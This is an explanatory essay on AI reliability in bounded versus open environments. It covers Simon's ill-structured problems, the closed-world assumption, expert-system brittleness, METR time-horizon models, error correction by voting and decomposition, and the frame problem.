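# Narrow and General AI in Open-Ended Task Environments

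## What are narrow AI, general AI and an environment that is hard to bound?

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built, tested and used for one specified job, such as playing Go or reading mammograms. General AI can take on many different jobs, including ones its makers did not specify. The field has pursued both since its beginning, according to *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a 2021 chapter from AI100, a long-running study based at Stanford University. The chapter classed all the leading applications of its day as narrow. Large language models have since come into wide use, and a single model can write code, summarise a contract and translate a letter. "General" has a weaker meaning here than in "artificial general intelligence", which usually implies the flexibility of a person. A general system may do some of its jobs badly.

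One view of AI engineering is that a system becomes reliable once people break its problem into specific tasks and measure the result of each. This could plausibly work in a board game, because the rules define what can happen and who has won. It is harder to judge whether it would work for much of what companies now want AI to do, because that work has no such rules.

### How many jobs, and in what setting

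Whether an AI system is narrow or general depends on how many jobs it can do. This is a separate question from how far people can specify the environment it works in, though discussions often conflate the two. An environment is bounded if people can write down its possible situations, the allowed actions and the measure of success in advance. It is open if the situations, the measure of success or the effects of an action cannot be specified in advance. Both narrow and general systems operate in both kinds of environment.

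| | Bounded environment | Open environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow system** | A Go program | A driverless car |
| **General system** | A language model extracting fields from invoices | An agent running a business |

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016, could only play Go. The rules of Go fix every legal move and its result. Later programs in the same line needed far fewer human games to learn from. Their training method was general, but the programs were still narrow because, as AI100 notes, what they learned applied only to the game in question.

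A driverless car has one job too, but its makers cannot list everything that will turn up on the road.

Invoice processing, by contrast, can put a general AI in a bounded environment. A language model that extracts the supplier's name, the date and the total from an invoice could also write a poem about it, but the task has a fixed list of fields, and a clerk can check every answer against the page. The environment stays bounded only while someone keeps it that way. It becomes more open if, for example, the model receives a reminder about an old invoice that looks like a new one.

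We need two more terms to describe the last combination. An agent is a model that takes actions with tools over many steps towards a goal. Its scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An agent that runs a small business has to choose stock, set prices and deal with suppliers, and no one can say in advance everything this will involve.

The driverless car matters most for the engineering view because it shows that limiting a system to one job does not by itself bound the job.

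### Three ways to be open

An everyday example is a system that answers a shop's customer email. Most customers ask where a parcel is or how to return a pair of shoes, and a manager could list the twenty most common kinds of message in an afternoon. But a widow may write to close her late husband's account, or a courier may write because he has mistaken the shop for a warehouse. Each kind of odd message is rare, but together they are common. Engineers call this the long tail, and it makes the range of situations the system faces open-ended.

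The measure of success is also open. The shop can count replies per hour and check that each one quotes the right order number, but judging whether a reply was good is harder. A generous refund pleases the customer but costs the shop money, and two experienced managers may disagree about whether to give it.

The effects of an action are also hard to bound. A discount code sent to one annoyed customer can end up on a bargain-hunters' forum, where several hundred strangers use it. A reply that promises delivery by Friday may commit the shop to a courier it cannot afford.

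Any of these three can be present without the others, which is useful in practice. If the system only sorts messages into eight folders for staff to answer, the messages are as varied as before, but the system has only eight possible actions, none of them does much harm, and a clerk can usually tell whether a message went into the right folder.

### Ill-structured and wicked problems

The distinction is much older than language models. Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six conditions that people had proposed for calling a problem well structured. Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, warned that they were not fully definite and that a problem could meet them to a greater or lesser degree. In plain words they are:

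1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical process for applying it.
2. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal and every state it may reach or consider on the way.
3. It can also represent the moves between states, including illegal moves that it might want to think about.
4. Any knowledge the solver can gain about the problem fits into that representation.
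5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Engineers now call the mechanical process in the first condition a checker, which is a procedure that decides whether an output is correct without redoing the whole task. Proof checkers and software test suites are examples. The other conditions mostly deal with the same things as the shop's inbox. Those about states, moves and knowledge concern situations, and the one about the outside world concerns effects.

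Simon used designing a house as an example of an ill-structured problem. There is no definite test of whether a design is right. Nobody can list all the structures and materials an architect might consider. Simon's examples range from geodesic domes to camel hides and ice. Architects also cannot fully predict the finished building from drawings and models. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and the New York air changed the colour of the Seagram Building in a way its designers had not foreseen.

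Simon did not conclude that such work was beyond computers. Architects do it by dividing it into smaller problems. They break the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure leads them to utilities, and the utilities lead them to a heating system that must keep the inside at 70 degrees when it is five below zero outside. Designing the heating system is a well-structured problem, even though designing the whole house is not. Simon found the same pattern in an old account of how the British navy designed a battleship. Some fourteen departments settled the details, and round-table conferences resolved conflicts between their requirements.

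This is an early form of the case for splitting problems into parts, though Simon acknowledged the risks. People working on one part tend to neglect its links with the others, and a later decision can undo an earlier solution without anyone noticing. He thought good organisation reduced the danger. He also thought that the boundary between well structured and ill structured problems was vague, and that AI would need no fundamentally new mechanisms to cross it. Chess gives his optimism some support. Simon classed a whole game of chess as ill structured in practice, because no machine could calculate the best move and programs had to maximise a rough score. Chess programs later beat even the best human players, largely through more computation.

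Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two professors at Berkeley, took a gloomier view in the same year. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, they called public policy questions, such as where to route a motorway or how to reduce street crime, "wicked problems". A wicked problem has no definitive statement, because how people describe it depends on the solution they have in mind. It has no natural stopping point, so planners stop when time or money runs out. Its solutions can be better or worse, but not true or false. Planners also cannot experiment freely, because a motorway is very hard to undo once it is built.

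The two accounts differ over what more knowledge and computing power would achieve. Simon attributed the difficulty largely to the amount of potentially relevant information and how little of it a solver can use at once. Rittel and Webber attributed much of it to people wanting different things, a conflict that a faster machine would not resolve. Both seem right about the shop, because a better model will recognise more kinds of message but will not determine how generous the shop should be.

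### The closed-world assumption

Logicians studying databases faced a version of the same issue. An airline's database lists the flights that exist and omits the far larger number that do not. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that it does not fly there. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) called this the closed-world assumption, under which anything the stored facts do not prove counts as false.

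Let D be the set of stored facts. The closed-world rule adds to D the negation of every basic statement that does not follow from D, and takes its answers from the enlarged set. Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, illustrated how this differs from ordinary logic with four teachers, a, b, c and d, and a table in which a and b teach student B. If we ask who does not teach B, the closed-world rule gives c and d, whereas ordinary logic gives no names because nothing in the table implies that a teacher does not teach B.

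That answer is correct only if the table is complete. Reiter wrote that the rule "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", which he thought was a fair assumption in most applications. The rule can also produce a contradiction. If a database holds only the statement that a fault is in the pump or the valve, it doesn't prove that the fault is in either one. The rule therefore treats both possibilities as false, which contradicts the statement. Reiter showed that this doesn't happen in consistent databases without either-or statements of this kind.

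Makers of an AI system rely on a looser form of the assumption whenever they treat their list of situations as the full list.

### Toy worlds and expert systems

Early AI programs depended on the strict form. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT around 1970, took commands and answered questions about a small simulated world of blocks and pyramids. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* points out that programs of this type did not store facts about which blocks were not resting on others. If they had no entry placing one block on another, they inferred that it was not there, which is sound in a world of blocks. Simon had already noted that the program's information about its blocks was complete and accurate, so anything it proved about them was true, whereas a robot in a real room has to keep revising its picture of the room.

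Researchers at the time hoped to reach human intelligence by building larger and larger worlds of this sort, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recalled in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (1998). Their methods did not get them there. Dreyfus and Dreyfus collected assessments from the period in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert wrote that perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, usually did well on very simple problems but got worse very rapidly as the tasks became harder. Minsky and Papert had a competing programme to fund, so their judgement deserves somewhat less weight. But three years later the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed programs of the sort that Minsky favoured and was just as disappointed. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows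 far faster than the number of pieces.

The next generation of programs, expert systems, stayed within one profession and did better there. MYCIN advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis, using rules that each paired a pattern with an action. McCarthy (1984) reports in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that, when physicians used it as intended, MYCIN scored above medical students, interns and practising doctors, and level with experts in bacterial disease. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, however, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then. MYCIN's rules could refer to bacteria, tests and antibiotics, but had no way to refer to death.

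McCarthy, another of the field's founders, called such systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually do not detect their own limits. The second fault is more dangerous. When a physician entered a bacterium that was new since the program's completion, MYCIN printed "unrecognized response", so the physician at least knew to look elsewhere, but the cholera advice looked like any other advice. McCarthy expected a doctor to catch the mistake, and thought the program did reasonably well if its user had common sense.

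Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote in *CYC* that working from a detailed specification had proved of little use in AI because the field deals with ill-structured problems. People cope with the unexpected by falling back on more general knowledge when their specialist knowledge runs out. *CYC* therefore set out a ten-year plan to enter everyday facts and rules of thumb into one large knowledge base for other programs to draw on.

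### Brooks's law

In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks turned this history into a rule that an AI system will meet a long tail of special cases, which take decades to find and fix, unless people carefully limit how they deploy it. He adds that the fixes are "AI-complete", by which he roughly means that each one requires a more powerful AI than the system being fixed.

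In Brooks's account, chess is an exception to the rule because it is a closed world. No unexpected piece can appear on the board, and brute computation handled the special cases. Roads, by contrast, have tumbleweed, blizzards and sheets of styrofoam. He also thinks that people underestimate the problem because a successful system usually has a person nearby who quietly makes up for its gaps. A robot vacuum cleaner has a handle so that its owner can lift it out of trouble, and the physician using MYCIN made up for that program's gaps in much the same way.

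Brooks supports the law with examples, not measurements, and "decades" is a strong claim about systems that now change every few months. Human drivers handle strange events with abilities that have nothing to do with driving. Brooks says that a system without such general abilities needs separate training for every rare event, so a system that had them might not. He dismissed that possibility for language models because he believed they cannot reason, a claim that later models have made outdated. His law therefore leaves two ways to deal with the long tail of rare events. Developers can keep the system away from these events or make it general enough to handle them, and the second option is more viable than he allowed.

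### Capability and reliability

MYCIN could match the experts and still give advice that would have let a patient die, so a system's capability needs to be distinguished from its reliability. Capability is what the system can do in at least some attempts. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the system does it, including under changed conditions, and how bad its failures are.

A system that answers 95 of every 100 customer emails well has the capability to do the task, but in a shop that gets 200 emails a day it makes about ten mistakes a day. The 95% figure does not show whether those mistakes are clumsy sentences or refunds to the wrong person, or whether they are random or all in replies to bereaved customers. Much of the public evidence about AI comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. A benchmark score is usually an average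 over those tasks, so it is better evidence of capability than of reliability.

An AI system can be unreliable even in a fully bounded environment, but there testers can search for its failures. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes such a search on TiZero, a strong program that plays a football video game. The method divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position, repeatedly altered the starting positions of play, and kept those where TiZero fell furthest short of another program. It found weaknesses across the pitch, including some involving the offside rule. The search was possible because a simulator can generate any position in the game on demand, whereas nobody has a simulator that generates every email a shop might receive.

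## Why would splitting a problem into small measurable tasks make AI reliable?

Decomposition means splitting a problem into smaller tasks, each with its own input, output and test of success. The smallest tasks are called steps. Suppose a job has s steps and a single mistake ruins it. If an AI system gets each step right with probability p, the job succeeds with probability p^s. At 99% per step, a job of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a job of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. To complete a 1,000-step job nine times out of ten, the system could make only about one mistake in every 9,500 steps.

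This effect is known as compounding error. The formula p^s assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody repairs them. In real work, people often do repair their mistakes. For example, a bookkeeper who enters a wrong figure may find it when the totals do not balance. How often AI agents notice and repair their own mistakes is an empirical question.

### Time horizons and the half-life model

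METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has collected much of the evidence. It gives agents a set of mostly software tasks and measures each task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits a curve to each agent's success rate against task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage rather than how long the agent works, since the agent is usually several times faster than the person.

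Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks and found that the horizon of the best models was doubling about every seven months. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple formula fitted the same data about as well as METR's curve did. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

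S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. By the same formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 3.2 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten.

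The half-life model is the continuous form of p^s. Ord took its good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can make the whole task fail, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from their mistakes.

Horizons have grown much longer since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. In January 2026, METR used 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at five hours and twenty minutes. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the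 horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. If a week is 40 hours and the half-life model holds, such an agent would be 80% reliable on tasks of up to 13 hours and 99% reliable on tasks of up to 35 minutes.

METR's time horizon estimates for individual models are rough. In January, METR had human timings for only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend across models is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

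METR's horizons were also originally measured on self-contained tasks that software can score, and most jobs are not like that. The November update added some tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates derived from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the two companies. By his calculation, the chart-based estimates at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

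### How well the half-life model fits

The half-life model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a larger gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5's first METR results, relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), show a typical gap, with horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The half-life model would predict 44 minutes at 80%.

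An analyst named Gus Hamilton fitted a curve with one more parameter, b:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^b)

When b is 1, this is the half-life model. When b is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to 0.37 for people. Every agent was below 1, which persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate in February 2026. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, the change makes a large difference at the reliable end:

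| Success rate | Task length, half-life model | Task length, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

The new curve predicts higher success rates on very long tasks. For the same agent on a 40-hour task, it predicts 20%, compared with 6% under the half-life model.

Nobody knows which curve is right at a 99% success rate. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The lack of data is a problem because businesses need a success rate closer to 99% than to 50%.

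Other work suggests that human time is an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the data determine the shape of the relation between human time and AI difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

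Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves cannot show that agents become steadier as they work through a task, even when b is below 1. For example, an agent with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and twenty hours on the rest would complete about 44% of five-hour tasks and 35% of ten-hour tasks. Its success rate falls steeply and then levels off, even though the risk of failure stays constant within each task, because its successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the group with the twenty-hour half-life.

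METR's data show this kind of variation. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the model would help only with the mixed group.

Repeated runs of the same task can partly separate the two explanations. In Zhao's model, if the risk per minute is constant within a task, the horizon for succeeding in all four of four runs should be a quarter of the horizon for succeeding in a single run. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the four-run horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Within the model, this implies that the risk rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised reading. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making production decisions, also found that the risk accelerates, and reported collapses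 within as few as sixteen self-directed steps.

The half-life model is therefore a fair rule of thumb near the 50% horizon, but it is off by up to a factor of two at 80% and unreliable at 99%. Whether risk rises or falls during a task remains unsettled. Still, on every one of these curves, an agent that can do a long task half the time is reliable only on much shorter ones, which is what matters for the engineering view.

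### Why splitting alone does not help

Under the half-life model, splitting a long task into short ones does not by itself make an agent more reliable. The chance of completing six 10-minute tasks in a row is the same as the chance of completing one 60-minute task, because the six probabilities multiply to give the probability for the full hour.

Splitting a problem into small tasks helps when something catches each mistake before the next step builds on it. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of getting each step of a 1,000-step job right, and a perfect checker reviews its work. If the checker can examine only the finished job, the AI needs about 23,000 full attempts on average, or 23 million steps, to produce a correct one. If the same checker can examine every step, the same AI repeats only the steps that fail and finishes after about 1,010 steps on average.

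A checker also makes an unreliable system usable. A system that is right one time in ten needs about ten tries per step, which may be practical if each try takes little computation. Large computer-checked proofs depend on this approach.

Short tasks may also make each step easier. Zhao ran four experiments with two open reasoning models on a synthetic task whose steps a program could check. In all four, the models made more mistakes on the same opening steps when the task was twice as long. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to search. A step may therefore be harder inside a longer job than on its own, in which case p^s with a fixed p overestimates success on long jobs.

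### Voting without a checker

Many steps have no checker, but a system can still repeat a step several times and compare the answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on the Towers of Hanoi, using MAKER, a system developed mainly by the AI lab of the company Cognizant. The puzzle requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

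MAKER makes a separate model call for every move. Each call contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The next call starts from that position, so no call has to include the full history of the puzzle.

For each move, the software repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if they match exactly.

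It also discards answers that are unusually long or badly formatted before counting votes. It replaces badly formatted answers instead of repairing them because Meyerson and colleagues found that bad formatting often accompanied bad reasoning, and a new call costs little when each call covers only one move.

The mathematics of the voting is short. Assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree on one wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every vote. This gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so these are also the odds that the right answer wins the vote. For all s steps to come out right, the probability is

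P = (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s)

For a model that is right 99% of the time and a job of a million steps, the results are:

| Required lead, k | Odds that the right answer wins a step | Chance that all million steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 99 to 1 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | practically 0 |
| 3 | about 970,000 to 1 | 36% |
| 4 | about 96 million to 1 | 99% |

Requiring one more vote of lead multiplies the odds of choosing the correct answer at each step by 99, while the number of calls grows only modestly. A lead of four takes about 4.1 votes per step on average, so the whole job needs about four million calls. A job a hundred times as long would need a lead of five. In general, for a job of s steps, the required lead grows with the logarithm of s, and the total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s.

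Voting makes a model's more common answer even more likely to be chosen. If the model is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, voting until one answer leads by four votes selects the right answer 16% of the time, which is worse than asking once. Using a checker instead does not require the right answer to be more common than the wrong one.

If each call covers several steps, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. When the model gets each step right with probability p, a response covering m steps is entirely correct with probability p^m. The other responses contain mistakes in different places, so few of them match each other and most of their votes are wasted. This multiplies the expected cost by a factor of 1/p^(m−1). At 99% accuracy per step, ten steps per call add only about 9% to the cost, but a hundred multiply it by 2.7 and a thousand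 by about 23,000. A designer with a good model therefore has some freedom in how finely to divide a task, but not much when the task has a million steps.

### The million-step experiment

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on random moves from the puzzle. Small models made about as few mistakes as advanced reasoning models, and the error rate did not rise with the number of disks. They chose OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini model because it had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models. They set k at 3, discarded responses longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and ran the puzzle with 20 disks. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

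The vast majority of the cost came from the first three rounds of voting, as the theory predicts. A few moves were much harder than average for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds. The formula, however, treats every mistake as independent. If that were true, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the entire run. When the researchers counted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, they found many more such moves. Discarding these responses reduced the number. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

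Meyerson and colleagues supplied a good deal in advance. They gave the model a strategy that works for any even number of disks and defined a step as moving one disk. They could also describe everything relevant to the next move in a few lines, since the position of the disks is the full state of the puzzle. They acknowledge this, and distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which means working out what to do. They also report promising early results from a version in which models propose ways to split up the problem and vote on them, though they had tried it only on multiplying large numbers.

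The researchers acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi without a language model. They reply that the puzzle tests whether a process built from unreliable model calls can run for a very long time. It is a good choice for that purpose, but it is weaker evidence about office work, where someone first has to find the steps.

### Moving steps into ordinary code

If a program can do a step exactly, an engineer can use the program for that step instead of the model. Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, tested this on a 3D scene editor. A user might ask it to turn a character's jacket red. The system has to find the objects the request refers to, choose an operation, extract values such as the colour, and split up requests that contain several operations. It may also have to name an unlabelled part.

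In the first arrangement, a language model did all of this, with a list of the valid names and operations in its prompt. Gowda, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, then used ordinary code to find objects, choose the operation and split requests wherever the wording was unambiguous. The test used 88 requests and nine models, with no extra training. The smallest model had half a billion parameters, and the strongest was Claude Fable 5.1.

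| Task | Smallest model, before | Smallest model, after | Fable 5.1, before | Fable 5.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the objects | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Choosing the operation | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Splitting combined requests | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Extracting values | 68% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| Naming unlabelled parts | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

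The smallest model improved from useless to nearly as good as the best, and a full run of the test took 11 seconds instead of 92. These results should interest companies that want to run a cheap model on their own machines.

Fable gained one percentage point. Its score for choosing the operation fell, as happened with six of the nine models, because the code chose less accurately than a strong model. Gowda emphasises that the scores became the same whichever model was in use. This happened because the same three of the 22 requests failed with eight of the nine models. Mistakes like these are easy to reproduce, and a programmer can fix each one permanently, but neither voting nor a better model will remove them.

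The method also requires people to write and maintain the code and to name the objects. Gowda gives three tests for whether a domain is suitable. Every object must have a stable name assigned by a person, the software must be able to list all the objects, and every operation must either work completely or fail cleanly. A file system or a database passes all three tests, while a photograph fails them all. The second test is the closed-world assumption that Reiter described for databases. In the scene editor, the model still had to name the unlabelled parts, and the score for that task still depended on which model was used.

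A rule that works for the usual case can also fail on an unusual one. Gowda's example is a table of bone names for animated characters, which fails when an animator uses different names. The evidence comes from only one editor, which Gowda built, and most of the results for the larger models come from a single run.

### Five conditions

Error correction can let an unreliable worker complete a long job reliably. The mathematics behind this is sound, but it applies to a real job only to the extent that the job meets five conditions. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle meets nearly all of them perfectly.

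1. The steps are known. Someone has to be able to say what the steps are, or to find them reliably as the work proceeds. MAKER started with a strategy and a definition of a move, and the scene editor had a fixed set of operations.

2. The steps are weakly coupled. Each step should need only a short description of the current state, and a correct answer to one step should not spoil another. METR deliberately chooses tasks that lack this property. It would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems.

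3. The results are checkable. There must be a checker for each step, or the right answers must resemble each other closely enough for software to count votes. Two good replies to an angry customer will rarely match word for word.

4. The errors are independent. A retry or a vote helps only if the next attempt has a fair chance of avoiding the last mistake. Correlated errors, which repeated attempts or several systems tend to share, survive any number of votes. Even in the Towers of Hanoi, a few moves showed signs of them.

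5. The list of cases is complete. Ordinary code handles only the cases that its programmer thought of. Voting depends on the list too, because engineers choose k from an error rate that they measured on a sample of steps. If the job later produces a kind of step that was missing from the sample, the measured rate does not apply to it.

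## Which parts of that argument fail when the environment cannot be bounded?

An open environment makes all five conditions for error correction harder to meet, some more than others. Engineers can often create weak coupling by design, and an imperfect checker is still useful. Gaps in the list of steps or the list of cases are harder to repair, because nobody can see what is missing.

### The frame and qualification problems

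To plan an action, a system needs to know what must be true for the action to work and what the action will change. When AI researchers tried to express common sense in logic, they discovered that neither the list of conditions nor the list of effects has an obvious end.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with the rules that painting an object changes its colour and moving an object changes its position. If a robot paints a red chair blue and then moves it, the robot cannot conclude by ordinary logic that the chair is still blue, because the rules allow for the possibility that moving it changed its colour. A programmer can add a statement that moving an object doesn't change its colour, but a world with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N such statements, or nearly 100,000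 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

Logicians have more or less solved this version with a default rule that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence that it changed. The wider problem is deciding which changes to look for. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard has to update its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot making tea mainly needs to register that it can now fill the cup, whereas one cleaning the cupboard needs to register that the shelf is clear.

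Considering more consequences does not help an agent if checking them takes too long. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates this with three imaginary robots, each of which has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The first robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery. It knows the bomb is on the same wagon but has not worked out that the bomb will come too. Its designers then build a robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just as this robot finishes proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and it is still marking thousands as irrelevant when its time runs out.

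The qualification problem concerns what must be true before an action can succeed. McCarthy's *Circumscription* uses the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and someone can always think of another requirement. McCarthy proposed a formal way to assume that nothing prevents the crossing except obstacles that follow from the known facts. He warned that this assumption works differently in puzzles and in life. In a puzzle, nothing outside the statement matters by convention, and MAKER's designers could rely on that. A person on a real river bank can only guess that the boat has no leak and that there is no bridge upstream.

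Language models have absorbed a great deal of common sense from text and do not work from a programmer's list, but they can still overlook an unstated requirement. In one well-known test, a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) treats this as a modern frame problem, because the question never mentions where the car is. The model in that study never answered correctly with a plain prompt, but an instruction to reason in structured steps raised its score to 85%.

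*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) introduces 1,145 questions of this type, each hiding an impossibility among distracting numbers. One kind involves carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. This figure is a poor guide to everyday performance because the researchers kept questions that a strong model had already failed. Opus 4.7 also did ten points better than its predecessor, and both have since been superseded. A more lasting finding is that models often had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it, since they could state the missing fact when asked about it without the surrounding task.

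One reply is that people never finish these lists either; they consider a few things, act, and are sometimes wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this does not explain how people know which few things to consider. His objection matters to a theory of mind, but an engineer only needs missed requirements to be rare enough. Broad knowledge makes them rarer, which gives a general system an advantage over a program built only for its own step.

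### Near-decomposability

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) used a parable about two watchmakers to explain why weakly coupled parts are so useful. Each watch has 1,000 parts, and there is a 1% chance of an interruption as each part is added. Tempus builds each watch as a single unit, which falls apart if he has to put it down. He completes only 44 watches per million attempts, the same 0.99^1,000 success rate as an AI system attempting a 1,000-step job with 99% reliability per step. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and joins them together, so he loses only about five parts' work when interrupted. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch.

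Hora's method works because each finished unit stays intact whatever happens to the others. Few systems have units this independent, and Simon called those that come close "nearly decomposable". His example is a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the differences within a room even out in hours, while those between rooms take days. Each room therefore behaves almost independently over a short period. The other rooms affect it over a longer period, but only through their overall temperatures, so one temperature reading per room is enough.

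Simon admitted that only a tiny share of conceivable systems have this property, but he thought it was common in nature and society because most things are only weakly connected to most other things. *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that in non-linear systems a small difference in one part can produce a large difference in the whole, which makes it hard to separate each part's influence.

Checking steps one at a time can miss long-run effects. Suppose the shop's email system gives a 10% discount to each customer who complains. Each discount may be sensible on its own, and a checker would approve them all, but after six months regular customers have learned to complain before they buy.

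A system can also fail when every part does exactly what its makers specified. Each leg of NASA's Mars Polar Lander had a sensor to detect touchdown, and the software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown to stop the craft tipping over. Engineers knew that the sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not describe it. In the most likely account of the lander's loss in 1999, no component broke, but the software took the false signal for a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres up.

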